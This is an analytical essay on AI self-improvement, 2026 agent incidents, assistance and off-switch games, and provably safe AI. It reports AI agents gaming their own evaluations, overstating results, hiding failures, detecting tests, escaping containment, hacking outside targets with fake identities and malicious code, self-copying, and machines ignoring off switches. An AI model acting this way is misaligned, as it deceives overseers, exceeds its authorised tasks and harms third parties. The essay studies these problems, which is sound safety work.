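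All these figures come from the companies, and some are weaker than they look. Anthropic concedes that its eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain, as Tom's Hardware points out. In another Anthropic study, models chose a better next research step than the human had in 64% of 129 cases, but the company had picked those cases because the human's choice left room for improvement. Anthropic also published no estimate of how much recent progress came from AI doing research and how much from extra computing power, more data and human ideas. Such an estimate matters because an AI could write all of a laboratory's code and still add little if most progress came from bigger data centres.

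METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in pace partly fills the gap. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) reports that the estimate is based on how fast the models' benchmark scores have risen since October 2025. Benchmarks measure ability better than lines of code do, but they still favour work that is easy to score.

Forecasts of how soon AI will develop its own successors vary widely. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May. Anthropic says recursive self-improvement is neither here yet nor inevitable, but could come "sooner than most institutions are prepared for". GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, says the process might speed up because only thousands of people do frontier AI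 research, and a company could run the equivalent of millions more by copying its models. But each extra researcher may find less than the last, and some tasks may be hard to automate. In its primer of 30 November, the AI Security Institute describes the pace and extent of automation as uncertain and says progress could slow down.

### Long tasks and new ideas

METR measures a model's ability mainly by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. On 20 November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year.

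These are mostly software tasks with answers that a computer can check. METR notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that performance drops substantially when the work is scored on its overall quality. METR also doesn't report the length of task that models complete 99% of the time, because measuring it would require many more tasks. A 50% success rate is very useful to a laboratory, since staff can discard the failures and run the task again. But it would be a serious handicap for an AI trying to escape human control, because one failed attempt could alert people.

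Owen and Bye, working for the American research group Epoch AI, tested whether models could match a recent human research idea. Among the models that did not already know of the human method, GPT-5.6 Sol did best, achieving 15% of that method's gain, while Claude Fable 5 achieved only 2%. Two newer models that knew of the method did better but still did not fully solve the task. As of October 2026, then, AI was much better at carrying out research than at thinking of what to try. That is a reason to expect a slower feedback loop than the company figures suggest, although automating the engineering alone could still save a laboratory a lot of time.

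In the same experiment, the models' write-ups overstated what they had achieved. A company that relies on AI to do its research also relies on it to report the results, so it needs a way to find out when those reports are wrong.

### Whether people can check the work

According to Faisal, De Zoete and Burnikell told Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always acts as its developers intend. They warned that AI systems might take over more of AI development, and speed it up, just as people became less able to monitor them. The two directors are a government's own technical advisers, and they support one of the main premises of the extinction argument, though they did not draw its conclusion about extinction.

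Part of the difficulty of overseeing AI is the volume of its work. According to ai-monitor, about 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flags roughly 100,000 records of their work, and people look at about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. Many flags are presumably false alarms, but Anthropic relies mostly on AI to identify them.

AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that such an arrangement can't be fully trusted. When AISI used the model to review another model's work, it missed 19% of the known safety violations. It missed 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning, which should have made the job easier. The reasoning may have made the violations look justified. GPT-6.2 Astra also hid failed results from reviewers.

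In 85% of test runs, the model suspected it was being tested, even though the testers had tried to disguise the fact. This does not prove that it behaves worse when it thinks no one is watching, but a safety test is useful only if the model would behave the same way elsewhere. Bostrom's warning that a system might behave well while it is weak used to be purely theoretical. Models can now do one thing this strategy requires, which is to tell when people are testing them.

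The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write, reported in February that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. It also concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, although they were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. Experts still disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was. That summer's incidents, which happened after the report was written, give some reason to revise its judgement about abilities, but not to reverse it.

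Testing can still catch a bad model. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after alignment tests, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, who runs safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorised. OpenAI gave up a product launch, which is evidence that a company will sometimes put safety before speed. The test results are also evidence that OpenAI had unintentionally trained a model with the faults that Yudkowsky and Soares predict. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. If that model usually detects signs that it is being tested, its better results are less reassuring.

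### The incidents of 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on their tasks. Some edited pages under the name of one of the site's administrators. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that the episode became public only around the start of September and that OpenAI seems to have known about it for months.

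The more serious case was the July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated for five days to manipulate their own evaluation, and roughly 700 of them then took part in the attack. OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face reported the break-in. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the agents' environment as "supposedly secure" and reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to Britain's AI minister to ask what the attack implied for the country's safety arrangements and whether the rules on reporting such incidents were adequate (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

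Anthropic's agents also reached the internet from an internal test environment and hacked into companies. Anthropic's published review of three real-world incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations identified containment failures and recommended tighter control of internet access, better monitoring, closer reading of the agents' records and checks on outside suppliers, according to *AI Security and Frontier Hazards* (2026), a research digest. In August, Reuters relayed a report that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing.

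AISI then had its own incident. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine evaluation. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff had set agents a cybersecurity challenge and run it 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs (8%), an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Jungco (2026), in *AI Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions in UK Cyber Tests*, counts 19 such actions by OpenAI and Anthropic agents, including deception and attempts to plant malicious code. Some agents invented human identities to trick people. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

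Eight months earlier, in December 2025, AISI's findings were more reassuring. When AISI published its first report on trends in frontier AI, the government announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. The change is striking, but it does not establish a trend, because both the models and the tests were different.

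A better comparison followed in September. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), researchers tested three OpenAI models in cybersecurity evaluations where other AI models simulated the outside world, so the agents could not cause real harm. They told the agents only to complete the evaluation. GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task more often than the older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects, which other organisations would then have installed. Constantin reports that it ran such attacks in 29.2% of the simulations (*GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, 2026).

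AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity to see what the model would attempt without them, so the figure does not predict how often customers will see an attack. If GPT-6 Astra recognised the simulation, it may also have acted more recklessly than it would against real targets, or more carefully because it expected people to read the results. The comparison with older models is more useful. GPT-6 Astra overstepped more often than they did, which suggests that developers' training is not steadily solving the problem.

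### Security failures or early signs

The British government thinks the incidents arose in test settings and that existing security practice would almost certainly have prevented them. Much of the evidence fits this view. AISI's agents had open access to the internet, some of their safety filters were off, and they had been told to hack something. An agent that hacks the wrong target when told to hack is less alarming than one that starts hacking while doing someone's bookkeeping. Anthropic's remedies are also standard computer security measures.

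Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it makes software sound like a person who has rebelled, and so hides more practical questions about how companies run it. He is right that the incidents do not show rebellion. The agents seem to have been trying to complete their tasks or get good scores, and nothing suggests that they resented being controlled. But the argument for loss of control does not depend on resentment. An agent that breaks into a company because this helps it to pass a test resembles Bostrom's pi-calculating machine on a small scale, and agents that coordinate to manipulate their evaluation are doing what Christiano warned about.

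Security practice explains how the agents got out, but not why they acted as they did afterward. Better security would have protected Hugging Face, but it wouldn't have changed what the agents would try if they found another opening. This matters little for weak systems, because containment is enough to stop them. But if a system can defeat its containment, much of the risk depends on whether it would try to escape.

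The government's argument also assumes that organisations will follow good practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI employ some of the people who best understand these risks, yet each failed to contain its agents, and OpenAI did not notice until the victim complained. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, also seems to think existing defences are not enough. *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* (Collins, 2026) reported in October that he wanted more action on unauthorised activity by AI agents.

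Existing practice may also become less effective as models improve. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which AISI published on 1 December 2026, describes a test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network's designers had planned for likely attacks, had its security reviewed and had not deliberately left a way in, but both models found one. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards and given them more initial access than it intended, and no human defenders fought back. Even so, the test shows that a network built to a respectable standard may not stop a current model, and the government's interpretation depends on such standards being effective.

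The incidents are best seen as both security failures and early signs of the predicted problem. Better security would probably have stopped these particular agents. It would have given developers more time to work out how to make agents that do not try to get around their instructions, but it would not have solved that problem.

### How far this reaches towards extinction

None of the incidents amounted to loss of control, and the damage was far below the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise. They mainly affect the 40% probability he gave his third premise, that systems which do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do. Agents from several companies have since overstepped their instructions in similar ways, which is a good reason to raise that estimate, though breaking into a website to pass a test falls far short of seeking lasting power over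 people.

Some of the abilities a takeover would need are also appearing separately. When researchers at Fudan University in China tested 32 AI systems, 11 copied themselves to another machine and ran there, according to *AI Security and Frontier Hazards*. The Hugging Face attack showed that hundreds of agents can cooperate without their developer noticing. A hostile AI would have to combine such skills with long-term planning and sustain them while people tried to shut it down. There is no sign yet that any system can do this.

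If today's small failures lead to disaster, the most likely route is through AI research itself. Anthropic has warned that misalignment which is rare and survivable now could compound as each generation of models builds the next, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control, Tom's Hardware reports. For example, a model with a slight tendency to hide failed results might train its successor on data that rewards hiding them. Anthropic also considers a better outcome possible, in which a capable, well-aligned model chooses to halt its own development. Nobody has observed either process over several generations. AISI found that GPT-6.2 Astra misses violations in other models' work, but that is evidence only about whether people relying on it would notice misalignment compounding.

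Losing control of an AI would not necessarily mean that it killed everyone, and the 2026 evidence does not settle whether it would. The agents had narrow tasks and no control over food, energy or weapons, so their behaviour gives little idea of what a superintelligence would do with people it no longer needed. The fact that nobody died is also weak evidence of safety, because these agents could not have killed humanity.

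## Would an AI that is unsure what people want be safer?

An AI that is unsure what people want would probably be safer, as long as it stays unsure. Stuart Russell proposes building machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences but do not start out knowing what those preferences are. Such a machine has a reason to ask questions, accept correction and let people switch it off, and Russell and his colleagues have proved this for some simple mathematical models. But the reason weakens as the machine grows more confident, and it can vanish if the designers made a mistake about what people might want. Researchers have recently extended the idea from toy problems to Minecraft and language-model agents, but nobody has yet shown that it would work for training a frontier model.

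### The trouble with fixed objectives

AI researchers have traditionally counted a machine as intelligent if its actions are likely to achieve its objectives, which people supply. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls this the standard model. It works for chess and Go, where the rules define winning exactly. In the real world, he argues, people have very little chance of writing down everything they care about, which is the King Midas problem. A more capable machine then makes matters worse, because it is better at achieving the wrong objective and at stopping people from interfering.

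Even a modest objective can go wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, uses an example from his textbook in which a robot vacuum cleaner earns a reward each time it cleans up dirt. Its best strategy is to keep dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. The designer could reward a clean floor instead, but that might give the robot a reason to keep the family out of the room.

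Russell thinks the mistake is to give a machine a fixed objective at all when there is a significant chance that the objective differs from what people want. He does not think that drafting the objective more carefully will solve this.

### The three principles

Russell set out his alternative in *Human Compatible*. On slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, he reduces it to three principles:

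1. The machine has a single aim, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can.
2. It starts out unsure what people prefer.
3. It learns what they prefer from their behaviour.

Under the first principle, the machine has no aims of its own, so it has no reason to preserve itself except where that benefits people. "Preferences" here means how a person would rank entire futures, which covers far more than what they ask for. "Behaviour" includes commands, choices and requests, as well as what people leave undone and what they have built. A city full of hospitals, for example, is evidence that people want to stay alive.

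The second principle makes a difference only if the machine can learn more about what people want. A robot that cannot find out whether its owner wants tea or coffee can only act on its best guess, just as if it had a fixed objective, but a robot that can ask has a reason to wait for the answer. Russell thinks the main difference between his model and the standard one is that information about people's preferences keeps reaching the machine while it runs. Uncertainty also gives the machine a reason not to interfere with things when it does not know how much people value them. In Russell's example of the acidified oceans, a machine that was unsure whether people cared about oxygen would have reason to check before using up a quarter of it.

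Russell's goal is provably beneficial AI, meaning AI that researchers can prove, under stated assumptions, will serve human preferences. The existing proofs are about mathematical models of machines. Showing that a real system matches such a model is a separate problem for formal verification.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned the principles into a mathematical model, now usually called an assistance game. It has two players, a human and a robot, which can stand for any machine. At the start, chance determines the state of the world, *s*, and a parameter, θ, that describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. On every turn, both players see the state of the world and choose an action, *a*<sub>H</sub> for the human and *a*<sub>R</sub> for the robot. Both then receive the same reward, R(*s*,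 *a*<sub>H</sub>, *a*<sub>R</sub>; θ), so the robot does well only by serving the human's preferences.

The original name, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, refers to an older technique in which a machine watches people and works out what they want. It assumes that people behave as if nobody were watching. But making coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor way to teach someone how to make it. A good teacher explains the steps and points out where the spare coffee is, and a good pupil asks what the buttons do.

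In an assistance game, nobody has to program the players to teach or to ask, because both raise the shared reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a person who wants paperclips and staples. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 49 cents to her and a staple 51 cents. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.02. A robot that concluded she mainly wanted staples would make 90 more, worth $45.90, for a total of $46.92. If she makes one of each instead, she loses two cents, but a robot that infers she values both about equally makes 50 of each, and the total rises to $51. Her best strategy is to make one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between about 45 and 55 cents.

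This works only if the robot interprets the hint as she meant it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated the best pair of strategies as if the person and the robot had agreed on them in advance, and left open how the two would come to understand each other in practice.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same approach to examine whether a robot would let people switch it off. The robot is considering an action but does not know how much the human would value it. The robot can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

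Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a human who always judges correctly, she allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot gains 4 by keeping its off switch, because the switch prevents an outcome that is bad by the robot's own standard. For Bostrom's pi-calculating machine, by contrast, being switched off is only a loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

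Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*. That is more than the 2 from acting at once only if *e* is below 0.4. If the robot is instead 95% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so deferring is better only if the human errs less than 5% of the time.

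| Chance that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect human | Deferring pays if the human's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

In this example, a robot that expects its action to be good should defer only if the human is less likely than the robot to be wrong. People would sometimes want that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and point out that it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. But a superintelligence might have equally good grounds for thinking that any adult's judgement was worse than its own.

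The pattern does not depend on one simplified model of human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's best choice for any beliefs it holds and any kind of human irrationality, and finds that this choice depends on only five statistics.

Keeping the robot as uncertain as possible would not solve the problem, because a robot with no idea what people want would not know which action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justified strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had many options. A company selling AI agents would therefore be under commercial pressure to make them more confident. The calculation also leaves out the value of the human's time. If consulting her reduced the value of deferring by 1, deferring to a perfect human would still be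 better than acting without asking at 60% confidence (5 against 2), but worse at 95% (8.5 against 9).

### When the machine thinks it has learned enough

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what she wants from those sources, and then decide for itself.

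MIRI developed this into a general objection, which it calls the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that defers because it has something to learn will stop deferring once it has learned all it can. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute with an AI that is trying to satisfy human preferences. The AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips and is unsure only about which colour humanity likes best.

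The natural defence of Russell's proposal is that a machine that has really learned what people want no longer needs correcting. But it can learn what they want only if their actual preferences were among the possibilities it started with. If it starts by giving those preferences a probability of exactly zero, no amount of evidence will raise it. Russell himself says that the proof of benefit depends on assumptions about the machine's starting probabilities.

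*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey 2017), which MIRI funded, shows how a small programming error can break the proof. In its example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action either gains 2 or loses 50. In one machine out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. That machine calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, both more than 1. It is still uncertain about θ and still learns from the human's instructions, but no instruction can change its choice.

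Adding an off switch does not help, because the faulty machine also calculates that it should ignore the switch. The error and the harmful value of θ occur together 5% of the time, so a loss of 50 in those cases lowers the average result by 2.5, which is more than the largest possible gain in the game.

Carey then makes the machine obey every shutdown command, whatever its calculations. The human can now achieve an average result of 0.9. But the problem returns if the machine can avoid situations in which the switch works. A large reward for shutting down gives even a sound machine a reason to switch itself off. If the reward exactly matches what the machine expects to lose by shutting down, it has no preference either way, so it will avoid the switch for even a tiny benefit.

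Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough to check rigorously, that would work even if the rest of the system were badly flawed. He thinks the module could be compatible with assistance games. His argument is persuasive because people need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake, which is also when the off-switch theorem may not apply. Uncertainty about what people want could usefully supplement an off switch that the machine cannot override, but it is a poor substitute for one.

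A machine can also become impossible to correct without any programming error. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) study a person and a robot who build one of two shapes from blocks. At one stage, placing a block at the side is the only sensible move for the shape she wants, but it is also one of two sensible moves for the other shape. If the robot assumes that she is only trying to build her shape, this move can at most double the odds it gives to the correct one. A robot that started out 80% confident in the wrong shape would still be 67% confident in it, and would finish the wrong structure. If the robot started out more than two-thirds confident in the wrong shape, nothing she could do would prevent this.

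The robot does better if it assumes that she chooses her moves partly to inform it. It then reads the sideways block as a deliberate signal and identifies the right shape in one step. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works for a class of games. But it requires people to have a distinct move for each thing they might want, which is harder to meet for everything people care about than for two shapes.

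### When the machine knows things people do not

A later paper that Russell co-wrote weakens the off-switch result even for a perfectly rational human and a machine that shares her goals. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows. In their example, a woman wants an AI to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

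| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks for permission, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1 on average. They average more, (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75, if the AI runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, which can crash her computer. Under the best strategy, the AI therefore acts without asking her half the time, even though neither of them has made a mistake.

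If the AI can tell the human everything it knows, she can safely make every decision. But Garber and colleagues prove that partial remedies, such as giving her more information or letting the two exchange short messages, can make the AI defer less often. They also prove that an AI which knows everything the human knows never needs to defer to her. This does no harm in their model, because the AI is acting in her interests. But if a superintelligence had an error like the one in Carey's example, its failure to defer would remove the human check that might have caught the mistake.

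### Whose preferences, and when

Russell accepts that people often act against their own preferences. When someone loses a game of chess, a machine that assumed people are perfectly rational might conclude that she wanted to lose. He says machines will therefore need a realistic model of how people think, including how they break large goals into smaller ones. He presents this as an unsolved research problem.

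People also disagree with one another. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), also co-written by Russell, studies a robot that serves several people at once. It points out that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply, so people may have a reason to mislead the robot. For example, someone who mildly prefers a park to a car park might act as if she could not bear the car park. In one of the paper's games, people have to show their preferences by choosing options for themselves. A liar then has to choose something she likes less, and the paper explores how far this discourages lying.

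Neither problem is much of an objection when the risk is extinction. Almost everyone wants humanity to survive and constantly shows it, so a machine would not need a perfect theory of human psychology or a fair voting system to learn that it should not kill everyone.

Changing preferences are more troubling. Russell asks whether a machine should serve the person of 2022, the same person in 2035, or some average of the two. He also warns that a machine might gradually mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, as propaganda already does. Such a machine could satisfy his first principle very well. Russell lists the problem as open and offers no solution.

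### From toy games to large models

For years, the main practical objection was that assistance games were too hard to solve. Earlier studies had used fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, (2025) built an assistant that helps a Minecraft player build a house without having seen the plan, which could be any of more than 10<sup>400</sup>. The assistant predicts both the plan and the player's next moves, and uses those predictions to look ahead as game-playing programs do.

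With a simulated player, the new assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built only 3%. Real players rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections, such as when a player broke one or two misplaced blocks and it then removed others itself.

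The experiment is good evidence that assistance games can work on a large scale, but it did not test whether the assistant would accept being switched off. It also shows how a training shortcut could easily undermine the safety argument. When a standard training method produced assistants that barely helped, the researchers tried rewarding the assistant only for its own actions. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might get more reward if it stopped the human from acting and did the work itself.

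This approach also has mathematical limits. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), another paper Russell co-authored, gives the first efficient methods that provably learn to play repeated assistance games well. In the long run, they guarantee the human and the assistant at least 1 − 1/*e* (about 63%) of the best achievable reward. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee more in every game, unless a widely held belief in computer science is false. Many real tasks may be easier than this worst case. But the guarantee assumes that the assistant's behaviour does not affect what the person wants next, which excludes the manipulation that worries Russell.

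*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest application to present-day AI, a method for language-model agents called REVOIR. The agent lists and weights several guesses about what the user means. It then simulates the answers to a possible question, and asks it only if the expected improvement outweighs the user's trouble. On a test of planning household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, while a model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when set to reason for longer, which suggests that developers cannot count on extra reasoning to make a model more deferential.

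Another language model simulated the users in these tests. REVOIR adds a decision procedure to an existing model without changing the goals that training gave it, so it does not answer Yudkowsky and Soares's objection that developers cannot reliably give an AI the goals they choose. Training might likewise fail to give an AI the goal of satisfying human preferences while remaining unsure what they are.

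Frontier models are still a long way from Russell's design. Developers train them to predict text and then to produce answers that people rate highly. This training does not give a model an explicit list of possible human preferences, with probabilities that an engineer could inspect or correct. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that it also discourages models from staying uncertain about the user's goals. In 2022 Russell expected the field to move back towards systems with clearly defined parts over the following decade, which would make his proposal easier to apply. So far, the leading companies have mostly continued to build large trained networks.

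Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models through assistance games instead. One model would play a person with a hidden task, the assistant would try to help, and a third model that knew the task would judge the result. Fooling the simulated person would then earn the assistant nothing. Their paper did not test the plan, which would work only if the judge was hard to fool. GPT-6.2 Astra missed violations when AISI had it review another model's work, which is a reason to doubt that the judge would be.

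Even if researchers solved all these problems, developers would still have to use the safer design. Russell thinks companies would have an economic incentive to adopt strict standards early, because one firm's failure could damage the whole industry. He is less hopeful about enforcement, because someone could remove the safeguards and release a dangerous system. He compares this to malware, which governments have never contained.

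## Could an AI be proved safe before it is used?

Engineers can prove some narrow systems safe if "safe" has an exact meaning and the proof's assumptions hold. For example, they can already prove that a small neural network will keep a simplified model of an electricity grid stable. Nobody can prove that a frontier model will not help wipe out humanity. That would take a mathematical definition of the harm, a good enough model of the world, and methods of proof that work on far larger networks. A government could still demand evidence of safety before letting a company release a model, but if it demanded proof, no frontier model would qualify.

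### World model, specification and verifier

Russell is also one of 17 researchers behind a broader proposal that does not depend on the AI being unsure what people want. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, and issues a certificate that other people can check.

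For a machine that makes DNA to order, the world model would relate genetic sequences to disease, and the specification would forbid any sequence that could help someone make a pathogen. The verifier would have to clear each order before the machine ran. Nobody would need to understand the AI that designed the sequence, because the guarantee would come from the check on its output.

Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone is not enough for dangerous systems, because it can find faults but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Testing is weaker still if a model can tell when it is being tested, as GPT-6.2 Astra often can. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by how much assurance each one gives, and the table shows the main steps on their scale.

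| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No measured assurance |
| 1 | Results of improvised tests |
| 2 | Results of standard tests, comparable between systems |
| 4 | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses |
| 6 | Tests that would cover every case if they ran forever |
| 8 | Tests that stop, with a known limit on how much they have left uncovered |
| 9 | A reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
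| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. They rank world models and specifications similarly. A world model might be a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, a model that experts have audited, or one derived from the laws of physics. A level 10 proof gives little assurance of safety if the world model is wrong.

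If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, then by the paper's formula a proof covering *n* steps supports a probability of at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> that the system will be safe. For a model with a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong each second, the guaranteed probability is 92% for a day, 55% for a week and 7% for 30 days. These are minimums, since a wrong model may not cause an accident. Because the guarantee weakens over time, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period and then verifying it again. They would also compare the model's predictions with events as they happen, and hand control to a simpler backup system if the two didn't match.

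### A controller for a small grid

Electricity grids are a natural place to try proving an AI safe before it is used. Balancing supply and demand costs Britain over £3 billion a year, partly because operators keep fossil-fuel plants in reserve, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*. AI could coordinate millions of car batteries and heat pumps instead. But PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, a British research project's page, reports that the industry isn't adopting the most promising method because it lacks safety guarantees.

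Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, studied a much smaller problem, which was how to control the frequency of a simulated local grid with two diesel generators and three wind turbines. The grid normally runs at 60 hertz, and the frequency should not fall below 59.5. When demand suddenly jumps, the generators slow down and the frequency drops. A wind turbine can help by giving up some of the energy in its spinning blades, but its controller must calculate how much within seconds.

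The researchers reduced the grid to a model with four variables: the speed of a generator, its mechanical power, its valve setting and the speed of a turbine. They then calculated near-optimal responses to many different jumps in demand and trained a neural network to imitate them. They restricted the training so that they could prove the result stable.

The proof uses a Lyapunov function, which works like the height of a marble in a bowl. The function is *V*(*x*) = *x*<sup>T</sup>*Px*, where *x* lists how far the four variables are from normal. The matrix *P* makes *V* zero when all four are normal and positive otherwise. If *V* falls at every step, the grid must settle back to normal, as the marble must roll to the bottom. A neural network is hard to analyse exactly, so the proof assumes only that each artificial neuron's output lies between two straight lines, and shows that *V* falls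 for every network behaviour within those limits. Standard software can check the resulting condition.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The four-variable model returns to normal | Proved |
| Frequency stays above 59.5 hertz | Simulated, with slight violations in some runs |
| Two such controllers work together without communicating | Simulated |
| The model is close enough to a real grid | Assumed, after comparison with a more detailed simulation |
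| The sensors and computers work correctly | Assumed |

The stability proof is useful because when Kamal and colleagues trained a simpler controller without a stability condition, it stopped the first drop in frequency but then made the grid unstable. But stability does not rule out power cuts, because the frequency could fall too far before it recovered. In the detailed simulation, the largest jump in demand took the frequency down to 59.35 hertz without the neural controller and to about 59.5 with it. The researchers argue that brief, slight violations of the frequency limit would not usually trigger power cuts, and that operators could set a stricter limit to allow for them. This is sensible engineering, but the proof does not cover it, or the filter that they added afterwards to ignore very small control signals.

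### Proof-carrying code and Scientist AI

Max Tegmark, a physicist, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, want to require safety proofs for almost everything a dangerous AI could use. Their 2023 paper, *Provably safe systems*, proposes that AI discover useful algorithms and then rewrite them as ordinary software with a proof attached, known as proof-carrying code. Computer chips would not run powerful programs without a valid proof. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus, the design software, the DNA machine and the drones meant to spread it would each stop for lack of a safety proof.

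Checking proofs in this way would guarantee that the protected machines obeyed their formal rules, however clever or hostile the AI was, because even a superintelligence cannot make a false theorem true. The guarantee would not cover harms that the rules left out, or machines without the protection. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore call for global standards, but chips already in use would not check proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues add that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover.

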